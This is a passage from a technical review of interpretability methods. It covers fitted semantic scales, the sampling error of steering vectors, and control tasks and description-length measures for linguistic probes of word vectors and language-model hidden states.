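If this is right, the improvement may have little to do with what the seed words mean, and other ways of restraining the fit should work without them. Hussain, Mata and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the contents of semantic representations from text, behavior, and brain data*, predicted 292 kinds of word ratings using a plain length penalty and no seeds. Neu, Dillon and Erk (2025), in *Interpretable dimensions support an effect of agentivity and telicity on split intransitivity*, also dropped the seeds. Their method takes pairs of words with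 clearly different ratings and adds a penalty whenever the higher-rated word fails to score above the other by a set margin, rather than trying to reproduce the ratings themselves. On Grand and colleagues' data, it did slightly better than the earlier method with seeds. So human ratings alone can be enough to find a useful direction, and FIT failed partly because of its fitting procedure.

### An accuracy score with a head start

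When a category has 50 words, each round of testing covers ten, and ten words make only 45 pairs. To get more comparisons, Erk and Apidianaki also compared every test word with each of the 40 training words. This adds 400 pairs, so in about 90% of the comparisons, one of the two ratings was used to fit the scale. The seed scale doesn't have this advantage because it uses no ratings.

To see how much this is worth, imagine a rule that puts every training word in its correct place and every test word in the exact middle. It knows nothing about the test words. Let $u$ be a test word's true position among the others, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The rule gets a comparison wrong only when the training word lies between $u$ and the middle, so on average it gets

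$$\int_0^1 \left(1 - \left|u - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|\right) du = \frac{3}{4}$$

of these comparisons right. If it guesses on the 45 pairs of test words, its overall score is (400 × 0.75 + 45 × 0.5)/445, or about 0.72.

FIT+S scored 0.71 with BERT and 0.69 with RoBERTa, no better than a rule that ignores the test words. Erk and Apidianaki also report the mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Because of the rescaling, predicting the average rating for every word would give an error of about 1. FIT+S did worse than that with both models: its errors were 2.0 with BERT and 1.9 with RoBERTa. With GloVe, its error was 0.7 and its accuracy was 0.80, so it did learn something about words it had not seen.

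The seeds' own errors, above 1,000 for all three models, probably come from the conversion to the rating scale and not from the seeds, so they are not a fair comparison. Erk and Apidianaki used linear regression to convert the projections, and an ordinary regression with a useless input predicts the average, which gives an error near 1.

The head start also exaggerates the contrast between weak and strong seeds. The middle-of-the-scale rule would raise a seed scale that performed at chance by 22 points but would not improve one that already scored 0.85. Some of the gain on the weakest scales is real, however, since the five weakest that Erk and Apidianaki list reached between 0.76 and 0.83, more than the rule achieves.

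Neu and colleagues scored the methods both ways, using GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and news text:

| | Test words and training words | Test words only |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 0.631 | 0.629 |
| Fitted with ratings and seeds | 0.779 | 0.701 |
| Fitted to the order of the ratings | 0.797 | 0.703 |

The seeds score the same on both measures, as expected. The method that combines ratings and seeds scores about 15 points higher than the seeds alone on the first measure and 7 points higher on the second, so about half the apparent improvement came from comparisons with training words.

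### Recounting two published rankings

Erk and Apidianaki print complete rankings of the test words for two combinations, from a separate run in which they fitted on two thirds of the words and tested on the rest. They don't give accuracies for test words alone, but we can count the correctly ordered pairs from the rankings:

| | Pairs of test words | Seeds correct | FIT+S correct |
|---|---|---|---|
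| Animals by size (13 words) | 78 | 49 (0.63) | 64 (0.82) |
| Clothes by wealth (21 words) | 210 | 166 (0.79) | 153 (0.73) |

Fitting improved the results for animals but made those for clothes worse. When the 21 garments are ranked from least to most wealthy, the sweatshirt comes 1st in people's ratings, 2nd with the seeds and 14th with FIT+S. Hats come 5th in people's ratings, 13th with the seeds and 19th with FIT+S. Erk and Apidianaki mention stockings as a case where the fitted direction corrects an estimate that was too high. It lowers them from 18th to 7th, but people ranked them 15th.

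One split of one category can't show that fitting gives worse results for clothes in general. The seeds scored only 0.62 for clothes by wealth over all five rounds of the main experiment, so these 21 words happened to suit them. But FIT+S scored 0.82 on the same combination there, and that figure alone would not lead a reader to expect that FIT+S could do worse than the seeds on new words.

FIT+S put all eight animals smaller than a dog below the other five, which accounts for 40 of its 64 correct pairs. Within the two groups, it ordered 24 of 38 pairs correctly (0.63). The lower accuracy within groups doesn't count against the direction, because any decent scale does better on pairs that are far apart. But we would also see this result if the direction separated large mammals from everything else and contained little other information about size.

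### What held-out words can settle

If a scale fitted to danger ratings accurately ranks held-out words, that is good evidence that danger, or something that goes along with it, is decodable from the word vectors. The held-out words' ratings played no part in choosing the direction. If the vectors held nothing related to danger, knowing how dangerous 40 animals are wouldn't help place a 41st. For the words used in fitting, however, the direction only gives back the ratings people supplied, as the shuffled ratings show.

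Shuffled ratings would be a better control if researchers also tested the resulting scales on held-out words. Erk and Apidianaki checked only whether a scale could be fitted to the shuffled ratings. Fitting FIT+S to shuffled ratings and then ranking new words would show how much of its accuracy comes from the seeds and the method, and how much from real ratings.

Testing on held-out words doesn't rule out confounds such as word frequency, because a confound usually affects the new words in the same way as the old ones. In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) trained GloVe and two other kinds of word vectors on a copy of Wikipedia with its words in random order. Shuffling removed the text's meaning, but words that occurred about equally often still tended to end up in the same region of the space. If rare words also tend to be rated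 as more complex, a direction fitted to complexity ratings will pick up rarity and use it to predict the ratings of held-out words. Frequency alone scored 0.65 for complexity and 0.63 for formality, so a fitted scale has to beat those figures, not 0.5, to be evidence of anything beyond frequency. Even then, part of its accuracy may come from frequency.

Categories cause the same problem. In *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*, Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018) trained classifiers to recognise properties from word vectors, testing on one held-out word at a time. They also tried labelling a word dangerous if it was among the nearest neighbours of the average of the dangerous words' vectors. The classifier had an F1 score of 0.88, compared with 0.58 for the neighbour method. F1 combines the share of dangerous things found with the share of "dangerous" labels that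 are correct. The classifier also told the rhinoceros from the zebra, so it had learned more than general similarity. But the classifier for whether things are made of wood scored 0.84, although Sommerauer and Fokkens had expected text not to reveal this property. They attributed the score to their examples, since many of the things not made of wood were animals and food, which a classifier could rule out by category. Comparing animals only with other animals, as Erk and Apidianaki do, removes the crudest version of this shortcut. A stricter test would fit the size direction on mammals and try it on insects.

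Choosing seed words by their results is also a form of fitting. Neu and colleagues studied whether verbs for deliberate actions behave differently in grammar. English speakers accept "the frozen lake" but not "the played child", and one theory is that the second is unacceptable because playing is deliberate. The researchers tried seed words for deliberateness and kept those that best predicted how acceptable people found such phrases. They dropped "intentional" and "deliberate", which made the predictions worse, and kept "you", "he" and "she". The resulting scale predicted acceptability much better than human ratings of deliberateness did, but the comparison favors the scale because the researchers had chosen its seeds using the same verbs.

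"Snore" and "sneeze" also scored fairly high on the scale, though nobody does either on purpose. Neu and colleagues therefore fitted further directions to ratings of nouns on qualities such as being alive, having goals and being likely to move. The direction for movement predicted the grammar almost as well as the seed scale, and the direction for goals predicted it least well. They concluded that their scale captured something closer to being animate than to acting deliberately. They found this by comparing the scale with directions for similar properties, and could not have found it from accuracy alone.

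Better representations can make fitting to human ratings almost unnecessary. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) returned to the 52 combinations on which Grand and colleagues had reached a median correlation of 0.47 with GloVe. They showed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 two extreme examples, such as a whale and an ant for size, and asked it to rate each of the other words. They used the difference between the hidden states for the two extremes as the direction. Without any fitting, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.817. A larger model could therefore learn from text much of what the GloVe scales missed. But Xu and colleagues took the hidden states from the second-to-last layer, just before the model gave its rating, so their direction may largely reflect the answer it was about to write.

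## Behaviour directions recomputed from different samples

Xu and colleagues computed each of their directions from a single pair of examples. To find a direction for a behaviour, such as flattering the user or preferring a small reward now to a larger one later, researchers usually take a mean difference over dozens or hundreds of examples. A different sample would give a different direction, and a short calculation gives a rough estimate of how different.

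### The expected error of a mean difference

Over all relevant examples, the average hidden state is $\mu_1$ with the behaviour and $\mu_0$ without it, and the true direction is $d = \mu_1 - \mu_0$. A researcher who estimates this direction from $n_1$ independent examples with the behaviour and $n_0$ without it gets $\hat d = d + e$, where $e$ is the sampling error.

Let $V$ be the total variance within a group, meaning the average squared distance between a hidden state and its group's average, and suppose both groups have the same $V$. Averaging $n$ independent examples divides the variance by $n$. The two averages err independently, so their variances add:

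$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert e\rVert^2 = V\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_0}\right)$$

Turning this into an angle takes one assumption, that $e$ is nearly at right angles to $d$. In a space of 4,096 dimensions with the variance spread evenly, only 1/4,096 of the expected squared error lies along $d$, so the assumption is reasonable. It fails if the hidden states vary mostly along $d$ itself. When it holds, Pythagoras gives the length of $\hat d$, and

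$$\cos(d,\hat d) \approx \frac{\lVert d\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert d\rVert^2 + V\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_0}\right)}}$$

Suppose the true direction has length 1 and the total variance within each group is 100. With 50 examples per group, the expected squared error is 100 × (1/50 + 1/50) = 4, so the error is about twice as long as the true direction. Even two groups with no true difference would produce a vector of length about 2. The cosine between the estimated and true directions is 1/√5, or about 0.45, with 50 examples per group. It rises to 0.71 with 200 and 0.91 with 1,000.

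Such a poor estimate can still classify well. If the variance is spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation along any one direction is 10/64, or about 0.16. Along the estimate from 50 examples, the groups' averages are 0.45 apart, nearly three standard deviations. If the projections follow a bell curve, a new example with the behaviour will score higher than one without it about 98% of the time. High accuracy on held-out examples is therefore weak evidence that the angle is right. An error in the angle matters little for a monitor that only ranks texts, but anyone who steers with the estimate adds a vector whose squared length is 80% noise.

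Often only one of the two groups is easy to enlarge. Concept activation vectors, common in work on image models, point from random images towards images that show a concept such as stripes. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) proved in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that the variance of such a mean difference is $V/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples, so doubling $N$ halves the variance. They also proved that the variance for trained linear probes shrinks at the same rate once $N$ is large.

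But they hold the concept examples fixed, which removes the $V/n_1$ term, and concept examples are scarcer than random ones. A typical concept in a widely used image collection has about 50. In the case above, 50 concept examples and unlimited random ones leave a squared error of 100/50 = 2, so the cosine can't exceed 0.58. Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments confirm that adding concept examples also makes the direction more stable.

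Conclusions drawn from a direction can vary even when the direction itself is stable. Researchers use these vectors to measure the share of zebra images for which a small step towards "striped" raises the model's score for "zebra". When the step barely affects an image's score, a slight change in the direction can change whether that image is counted. Wenkmann and Garreau found that, in most settings, the variance of this share stayed roughly constant as $N$ grew, and they recommend averaging the share over several runs.

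### Thirty-six behaviours in one model

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured sampling error on 36 datasets of two-choice questions with a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. In one dataset, the model chooses between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week. Braun ran each question once with the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the other answer, then subtracted one hidden state from the other. The steering vector is the average of these differences. Because both runs share a question, much of its contribution cancels. The steering vector's expected squared error is then the variance of the differences divided by the number of pairs, which is usually smaller than the formula for separate groups gives.

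For each dataset, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs, then computed vectors from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, drawing 25 subsets at each size. In most datasets, the average cosine similarity between these vectors and the reference was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150.

These figures are somewhat flattering because every subset came from the same 500 pairs as the reference. Even if the differences were pure noise, a subset of $n$ pairs would have an expected cosine of about $\sqrt{n/500}$ with the reference, or 0.45 for 100 pairs and 0.55 for 150. The reference also has sampling error of its own. If $v$ is the variance of the differences divided by the squared length of the true direction, the cosine that Braun measured should be about

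$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + v/500}{1 + v/n}}$$

A dataset that scores exactly 0.9 with 100 pairs has a $v$ of about 31, so its cosine with the true direction is 0.87. The overlap therefore makes little difference here, though it would make a large one in a dataset with a weaker direction. Braun used 250 pairs for the steering experiments, and the same $v$ gives a cosine of 0.94 with that many.

Steering was still unreliable. Adding the vector made the model favour the intended answer less on about a third of the test questions. The share ranged from 3% in one dataset to 50% in another. Sampling error is too small to explain so many failures.

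Steering worked better in datasets where the individual pairs agreed more, as measured by the average cosine between each pair's difference and the mean difference. It also worked better where the two groups of hidden states overlapped less along the steering vector. A typical pair difference was about twice as long as the mean vector in the datasets that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long in the hardest, because differences that point in different directions cancel when averaged. Lengths varied little within a dataset, so these ratios imply average cosines of about 0.5 in the easiest datasets and below 0.25 in the hardest.

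More pairs would give a more precise estimate of the average, but would not make the pairs agree. Braun concludes that a single direction approximates some behaviours poorly. As Braun acknowledges, the evidence is a correlation across datasets in one model, but it is consistent with precise averages and erratic results.

Braun also fitted classifiers to the hidden states, and they separated the two groups with little or no overlap, even in a dataset that was hard to steer. This is weak evidence about the behaviour, because Braun checked the separation on the same 1,000 hidden states used for fitting, and a classifier with 4,096 weights can overfit that many, as FIT did with the animal ratings.

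### Split-half and bootstrap checks

Researchers can't compare their direction with the true one, but they can estimate its sampling error from the examples they have.

For a split-half check, divide the examples at random into two halves, compute a direction from each, and take the cosine between them. Repeat this about 100 times and call the average $r$. It will be lower than the cosine between the full-data direction and the true one, because each half has only half the examples and both directions are noisy. Under the same right-angle assumption as before, the correction is

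$$\cos(d,\hat d) \approx \sqrt{\frac{2r}{1+r}}$$

The fraction under the root is the Spearman–Brown correction, a standard tool for judging psychological tests. *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (2026) applies it to people's scores on semantic scales. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) explains the square root as the correlation a noise-free prediction would reach.

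For a bootstrap check, draw a new sample of the same size from each group with replacement, so that some examples appear twice and others not at all. Recompute the direction, take its cosine with the full-data direction, repeat a few hundred times, and call the average $s$. This number is too high, because the full-data direction already contains the sampling error of the original examples and every new sample inherits it. For a mean difference, the correction works out as

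$$\cos(d,\hat d) \approx \sqrt{2 - \frac{1}{s^2}}$$

In the earlier example, the uncorrected checks would give these values:

| Examples per group | Cosine with the true direction | Split-half cosine | Bootstrap cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| 200 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

A mean difference that is pure noise has a bootstrap cosine of about 0.71, so a fairly high value can be very weak evidence that a direction is accurate. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) treats directions for moral concepts as stable when their bootstrap cosine is above 0.8, and reports averages of 0.74 to 0.80 in the model's early layers. For a mean difference, a bootstrap cosine of 0.8 would imply a cosine of 0.66 with the true direction, and 0.74 would imply only 0.42. This conversion is a rough guide here because the paper's directions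 came from probes, but its advice to treat the early layers with caution is sound.

Both checks assume that the examples are independent. If several examples share a topic or a speaker, the researcher has to keep them together when splitting or resampling. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) uses 100 pairs of positive and negative sentences on 25 topics and always puts all four pairs on a topic in the same half.

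*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, 2026) shows how much the grouping of samples matters. Kuli built emotion directions for Moshi, a model that listens and speaks, from 800 recordings per emotion, but only ten people made the recordings. An anger direction built from five of the speakers had a cosine of only 0.65 with one built from the other five. A random split of the recordings would have put every speaker in both halves, so similarity due to their individual voices would have counted as agreement about anger.

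The split also gives a baseline for comparing different directions. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) points out that two noisy estimates of the same direction will not reach a cosine of 1, so the cosine between two different directions should be compared with the cosine between separate estimates of each. Across separate groups of speakers, Kuli's directions for anger and surprise had a cosine of 0.60, almost as high as the 0.65 between two estimates of the anger direction. Steering towards anger produced speech that an emotion classifier scored higher for happiness than for anger. Yet a probe could tell angry from surprised recordings with up to 92% accuracy, so the hidden states contained a distinction that the mean differences largely missed.

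### A stable direction can still be the wrong one

Suppose the examples with a behaviour are also longer than those without it. The estimate is then $\hat d = d + c + e$, where $d$ is the true direction, $c$ is the displacement due to example length, and $e$ is sampling error. Collecting more examples of the same kind shrinks $e$ but does not change $c$. If $c$ is orthogonal to $d$ and equal in magnitude, the estimate's cosine with the true direction levels off at 0.71, while the split-half and bootstrap cosines both approach 1. The same can happen when true and false statements also differ in some other way.

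In one prompt format, Braun put an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour before each question and left out the answer. In most datasets, the direction computed from ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the full-data direction. This agreement could come from the wording of the instructions, which may shift every pair similarly. These vectors steered no more reliably than those from the other formats. Across seven prompt formats, the cosines between vectors for the same behaviours ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Some of that spread arises because Braun read the hidden state at the answer in some formats and just before it in others. Still, two vectors with a cosine of 0.07 can't both lie close to a single direction for the behaviour, even if each is stable across samples.

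In *Molecules Meet Language*, Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to compress and reconstruct written formulas for about 794,000 molecules, then fitted linear probes that predict chemical properties from its vectors. Over 100 bootstrap samples, the median cosine was close to 1 for nearly every property. They note that sampling error was bound to be small, because they had about 636,000 molecules to fit and only 256 numbers in each vector.

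However, the number of non-hydrogen atoms had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the length of the written formula, so a probe could predict it well by reading length. Elabid and colleagues found that the property directions lined up with the directions for length and other features of the text far more than random directions did. They then removed the part of each property that those features could predict and refitted the probes. The share of variation that the probes explained in new molecules fell from 98% to 66% for the atom count, and from 90% to 83% for the proportion of carbon atoms with only single bonds.

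The bootstrap cosines were close to 1 both before and after this correction, so they didn't show which properties depended heavily on the text. Elabid and colleagues warn that stability alone is not evidence that a direction is free of confounds. Their test with shuffled labels couldn't detect the problem either, because shuffling breaks both a property's link to formula length and its link to the molecule.

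## Part-of-speech probes tested on random labels

A control can expose a shortcut only if it removes the property and leaves the shortcut available, which the shuffled labels for the molecules did not do. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) built such a control for probes that memorise words.

Hewitt and Liang trained probes to do part-of-speech tagging, labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb, an adjective and so on. The sentences came from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection whose 45 tags distinguish, for example, singular nouns from plural ones. The hidden states came from ELMo, a 2018 model whose two layers adjust each word's starting vector to the sentence around it. Each probe took one hidden state at a time as input. They trained each probe on almost 40,000 sentences and tested it on others.

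Testing a probe on new sentences does little to rule out memorisation, because most of the words in those sentences also appeared in training. A probe that identifies the word "dog" from its hidden state and assigns the tag it had in training will usually be right. Its accuracy would then show that ELMo's hidden states identify the word, but not that ELMo has learned anything about nouns.

To measure how far memorising could take a probe, Hewitt and Liang drew one random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave it to every occurrence of that word, whatever the sentence. They call this a control task. They drew common tags more often than rare ones, to match the real data. A probe's selectivity is the difference between its two scores:

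$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real tags} - \text{accuracy on random tags}$$

The random tag must stay fixed for each word. If every occurrence got its own random tag, no probe could beat chance on new sentences, so even a probe that had memorised a part of speech for every word would look selective.

### A control task with six words

Take six words and two tags, and toss a coin for each word:

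| Word | Real tag | Control tag |
|---|---|---|
| king | noun | verb |
| river | noun | noun |
| spoon | noun | verb |
| sing | verb | verb |
| eat | verb | noun |
| love | noun in "love is blind", verb in "they love cheese" | noun |

Suppose a probe has trained on every word except "spoon". If the model's representations of nouns are close together, the probe can predict the real tag of "spoon" from its representation. The control tags of the other five words don't help predict the control tag of "spoon", so the probe can't do better than chance until it has trained on "spoon" and memorized the tag. The real tag of "love" depends on the sentence, but its control tag never changes.

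The number of such tags a probe can memorise depends on the shape of its boundary and on the word vectors. If the six words are points in a plane, with no three on a line, a straight line can separate the "nouns" from the "verbs" in exactly 32 of the 64 possible outcomes of the coin tosses. With five numbers per word, a flat boundary can in general separate them in all 64. A sufficiently curved boundary can do so even in the plane. ELMo's layers have 1,024 numbers per word, so even a linear probe can memorise many random tags.

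### What limiting the probe did

Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with multilayer ones, which pass the hidden state through an extra layer of units and can therefore draw curved boundaries. These are the percentages for ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One extra layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
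| Linear, squeezed through 10 numbers | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One extra layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes' accuracies are within 0.3 points of one another on real tags but differ by almost 29 points on random tags. The large multilayer probe's extra 0.1 points of accuracy on real tags could easily come from its greater capacity to memorise.

Dropout, the most popular way of restraining multilayer probes at the time, did not reduce memorising. It randomly switches off parts of the input and the extra layer during training, and it raised the large probe's score on random tags from 92.8% to 93.4%. This makes sense if dropout mainly helps a probe apply what it has learned to new sentences, because memorised tags also apply there. Training on fewer sentences and penalising large weights both reduced memorising.

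Low selectivity is evidence that a probe could have memorised the real tags, not that it did. Hewitt and Liang also examined the probes' errors. Their multilayer probe often mislabelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, and the linear probe did so less often. They suspect that the multilayer probe had learned to combine two clues, that the word was a name and that it ended in "s", to make a distinction that ELMo itself may not encode.

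Restricting a probe can also make it miss information. In a second task, the probes had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, such as the verb for its subject. The simplest probe scored 89.0% and the one with an extra layer scored 92.3%. But the second probe scored 93.0% on the random version of the task, so its selectivity was −0.7. Hewitt and Liang took the higher accuracy on the real task as a sign that the simpler probe can't extract some information about sentence structure. They suggested using a multilayer probe for this task, but tuning it for selectivity.

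### Two layers of ELMo

Earlier studies had found that ELMo's first layer was slightly better than its second for part-of-speech tagging. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was also more accurate on the first layer, with 97.2% against 96.6%. But its selectivity was higher on the second layer, with 31.4 against 26.0.

Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives the scores on random tags, which were 71.2% for the first layer and 65.2% for the second. The second layer is therefore more selective only because random tags are harder to memorise from it. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer because it is closer to the starting vectors, and that probes use the word's identity to guess its real tag. That could explain the first layer's small lead in accuracy, but it doesn't show that the second layer holds more about parts of speech.

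Conditional probing, which measures what a hidden state adds to a baseline, later gave a more direct answer. Hewitt and colleagues trained one probe on ELMo's starting vector alone and another on the starting vector joined to the hidden state, then compared how well they predicted the tags:

$$\text{score}\big([\text{starting vector};\ \text{hidden state}]\big) - \text{score}\big([\text{starting vector};\ 0]\big)$$

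The scores are in bits of uncertainty removed. A probe on the first layer's hidden states alone scored 0.20 bits higher than a probe on the starting vectors, and a probe on the second layer's scored 0.16 bits higher. When every probe also received the starting vector, the differences were 0.21 and 0.20 bits, so the first layer still led, but barely. Someone choosing between the layers by selectivity would have picked the second.

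### Should a probe be weak?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea of holding probes back. They take the aim of probing to be an estimate of mutual information, which is how much knowing the hidden state $R$ reduces uncertainty about the tag $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T\mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty before seeing the hidden state and $H(T\mid R)$ is what remains afterwards. Nobody can compute the second term directly, but a probe $q$ gives an upper limit on it. The probe's average prediction loss is

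$$H_q(T\mid R) = H(T\mid R) + \text{KL}$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative. So $I(T;R)$ is at least $H(T) - H_q(T\mid R)$. For English tags, $H(T)$ was 3.61 bits and the loss of a strong probe on BERT was 0.23, which means that BERT's hidden states carry at least 3.38 bits. A weaker probe would have a larger loss and give a lower figure, though nothing about BERT would have changed. On this view, the best probe always gives the best estimate, and asking whether the representation encodes the tags or the probe learned the task is a "false dichotomy".

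The argument is valid but has an odd consequence, which Pimentel and colleagues point out themselves. BERT almost certainly gives different sentences different vectors, so a perfect probe could recover the sentence from its vectors and tag it from scratch. The hidden states therefore contain exactly as much information about the tags as the plain text does, and we could learn about English from a perfect probe but not about BERT.

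Hewitt and colleagues answer with the example of an encrypted document, which contains the same information about its topic as the readable version but is useless without the key. They conclude that researchers should measure what a particular family of probes, such as linear ones, can extract, instead of mutual information. Limiting the probe then helps define what is being measured and is no longer a flaw in the estimate.

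This reply is convincing when the goal is to judge what a model has learned. Pimentel and colleagues concede that ease of extraction is reasonable to study, and their experiments show why it can't be avoided. In six of eleven languages, their probes predicted tags no better from BERT than from fixed word vectors, and in Turkish they did 0.13 bits worse with BERT. BERT's hidden states also identify the word, so the probes could not have done worse with them if they had measured information. With limited data, they were measuring how easy the tags were to learn.

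Pimentel and colleagues also question penalising a probe for memorising, since learning words is a large part of learning a language. The objection is fair when a probe is chosen by selectivity alone, because that rewards a probe simply for memorising poorly. It matters less when selectivity is used to check a probe chosen for other reasons.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried to reconcile the two camps. Rearranging the formulas above gives

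$$H_q(T\mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \text{KL}$$

so a low loss can come from an informative representation or from a probe that has learned the task well, and the dichotomy stands. They also argue that selectivity is nearly equivalent to Pimentel and colleagues' own control, which compares hidden states with fixed word vectors. But their derivation treats the random tags as independent of the hidden states. In Hewitt and Liang's task they aren't, because the word determines its random tag and the hidden state reveals the word. The experiments don't support near-equivalence either. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two measures was between 0.09 and 0.16 in three languages. Zhu and Rudzicz consider this good agreement because two versions of the same control, one using accuracy and one using loss, correlate no better. Measures that correlate at 0.16 will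 still often favour different probes.

### Counting the effort as well as the accuracy

Another response is to measure how hard it is for a probe to predict the tags. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine a sender who has the hidden states and their tags, and a receiver who has only the hidden states. The sender must transmit the tags in as few bits as possible.

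In one version, the sender transmits the first 0.1% of the tags without any compression. Both sides train the same probe on those tags. The sender uses its predictions to compress the next batch, both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and so on until the receiver has all the tags. With $K$ possible tags, $n$ tags in the first batch and $B$ batches in all, the total length is

$$L = n\log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{B} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_j}$$

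where $q_j$ is the probability that the probe trained on all earlier batches gives to the correct tags of batch $j$. The message is short only if the probe predicts well after few examples. A probe that has to learn each word separately keeps paying for words it hasn't seen.

Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with a large probe that had two extra layers. They report lengths in thousands of bits:

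| | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the starting vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, because a word's starting vector is the same in every sentence and so can't indicate whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given one. But the random tags had a much longer description length, meaning they took far more bits to send. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of ten probe designs, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

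A second version of the method counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and removes units that add more bits than they save. On the language model's first layer, it left 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers when the labels were real tags, and 272 and 260 when they were random. The method therefore restricts the probe's size automatically, whereas Hewitt and Liang chose their restrictions by hand.

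Voita and Titov's method is the better choice when probe capacity is the main worry. It still requires choosing a type of probe, and a confound that is easy to read can also produce a short message. As a compromise, *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends reporting the best accuracy at each level of complexity rather than the result of a single probe.

### Random labels depend on the representation too

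Hewitt and Liang wrote that control tasks "can only be learned by the probe itself". Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested that assumption on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Besides two ordinary probes, they used a method that trains a short prefix, a sequence of vectors placed before the text, so that GPT-2 itself outputs the tag. They ran everything again on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. If the random tags depended on the probe alone, the scores should have stayed about the same:

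| Accuracy on random tags | Trained GPT-2 | Random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained prefix | 74.5% | 7.7% |
| Multilayer probe | 69.6% | 45.7% |
| Linear probe | 48.8% | 35.8% |

All three scores fell, and the prefix's score fell almost to zero. A probe has to recognise a word before it can look up the word's tag, and words are much easier to recognise from some representations than from others. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's layers relied on this difference. The same linear probe scored 71.2% on random labels with one layer and 65.2% with the other.

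The prefix had the lowest selectivity of the three methods, with a gap of 19.8 points between its accuracy on real and random tags. But in a model with random weights, it did hardly better on real tags than always guessing the most common one, so it had learned very little by itself. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the representation. Comparing selectivities on the same hidden states can show that one probe memorises more than another, but comparing them across layers or models does not separate the probe's capacity from how clearly each representation identifies words.

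### Matching the control to the shortcut

Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. Researchers still use the original design for word-level properties. For example, *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) uses it with probes for parts of speech and names. A control for any other kind of property has to include whatever shortcut a probe might use to predict that property.

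Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, had two models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, reason step by step through questions from 25 tasks. They copied hidden states from the reasoning, one at a time, into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately. Some states made the second run answer correctly, but most didn't. They then used a linear probe to predict from a state alone whether it would work. On new questions, the probe's average AUROC (the chance that it ranks a random working state above a random failing one) was 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen.

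A probe could do fairly well just by estimating how far into the reasoning a state occurs, because earlier states work more often than later ones. Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls for this shortcut. The first gives all states at the same position one random label, just as Hewitt and Liang gave all occurrences of a word one random tag. The second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but separates the labels from their questions.

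Selectivity, now the difference between two AUROCs, was 0.221 for Llama and 0.197 for Qwen with the first control, and 0.284 and 0.263 with the second. The second control tests more directly whether position explains the original result, because a probe that used only each position's success rate would do equally well on the real and the shuffled labels. The probes trained on shuffled labels averaged only 0.55 and 0.53, so position explains little of the original result. The result was much weaker than average for Qwen on questions about causes, where the AUROC was 0.52 and the selectivity was 0.04, less than the typical variation between groups of test questions.

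If the labels had been shuffled across all positions, the shuffled-label probe would have scored about 0.5, and the real probe's advantage over it would have included everything the real probe gained from position.

Neither control accounts for question difficulty. If nearly any state works for an easy question and hardly any for a difficult one, a probe can score well by recognising easy questions. Shuffling labels across questions removes that shortcut from the control, so Mehrafarin and Konstas's selectivity would be high even if the probe couldn't tell a useful state from a useless one within the same piece of reasoning. Shuffling labels among the states of one question would test for this.

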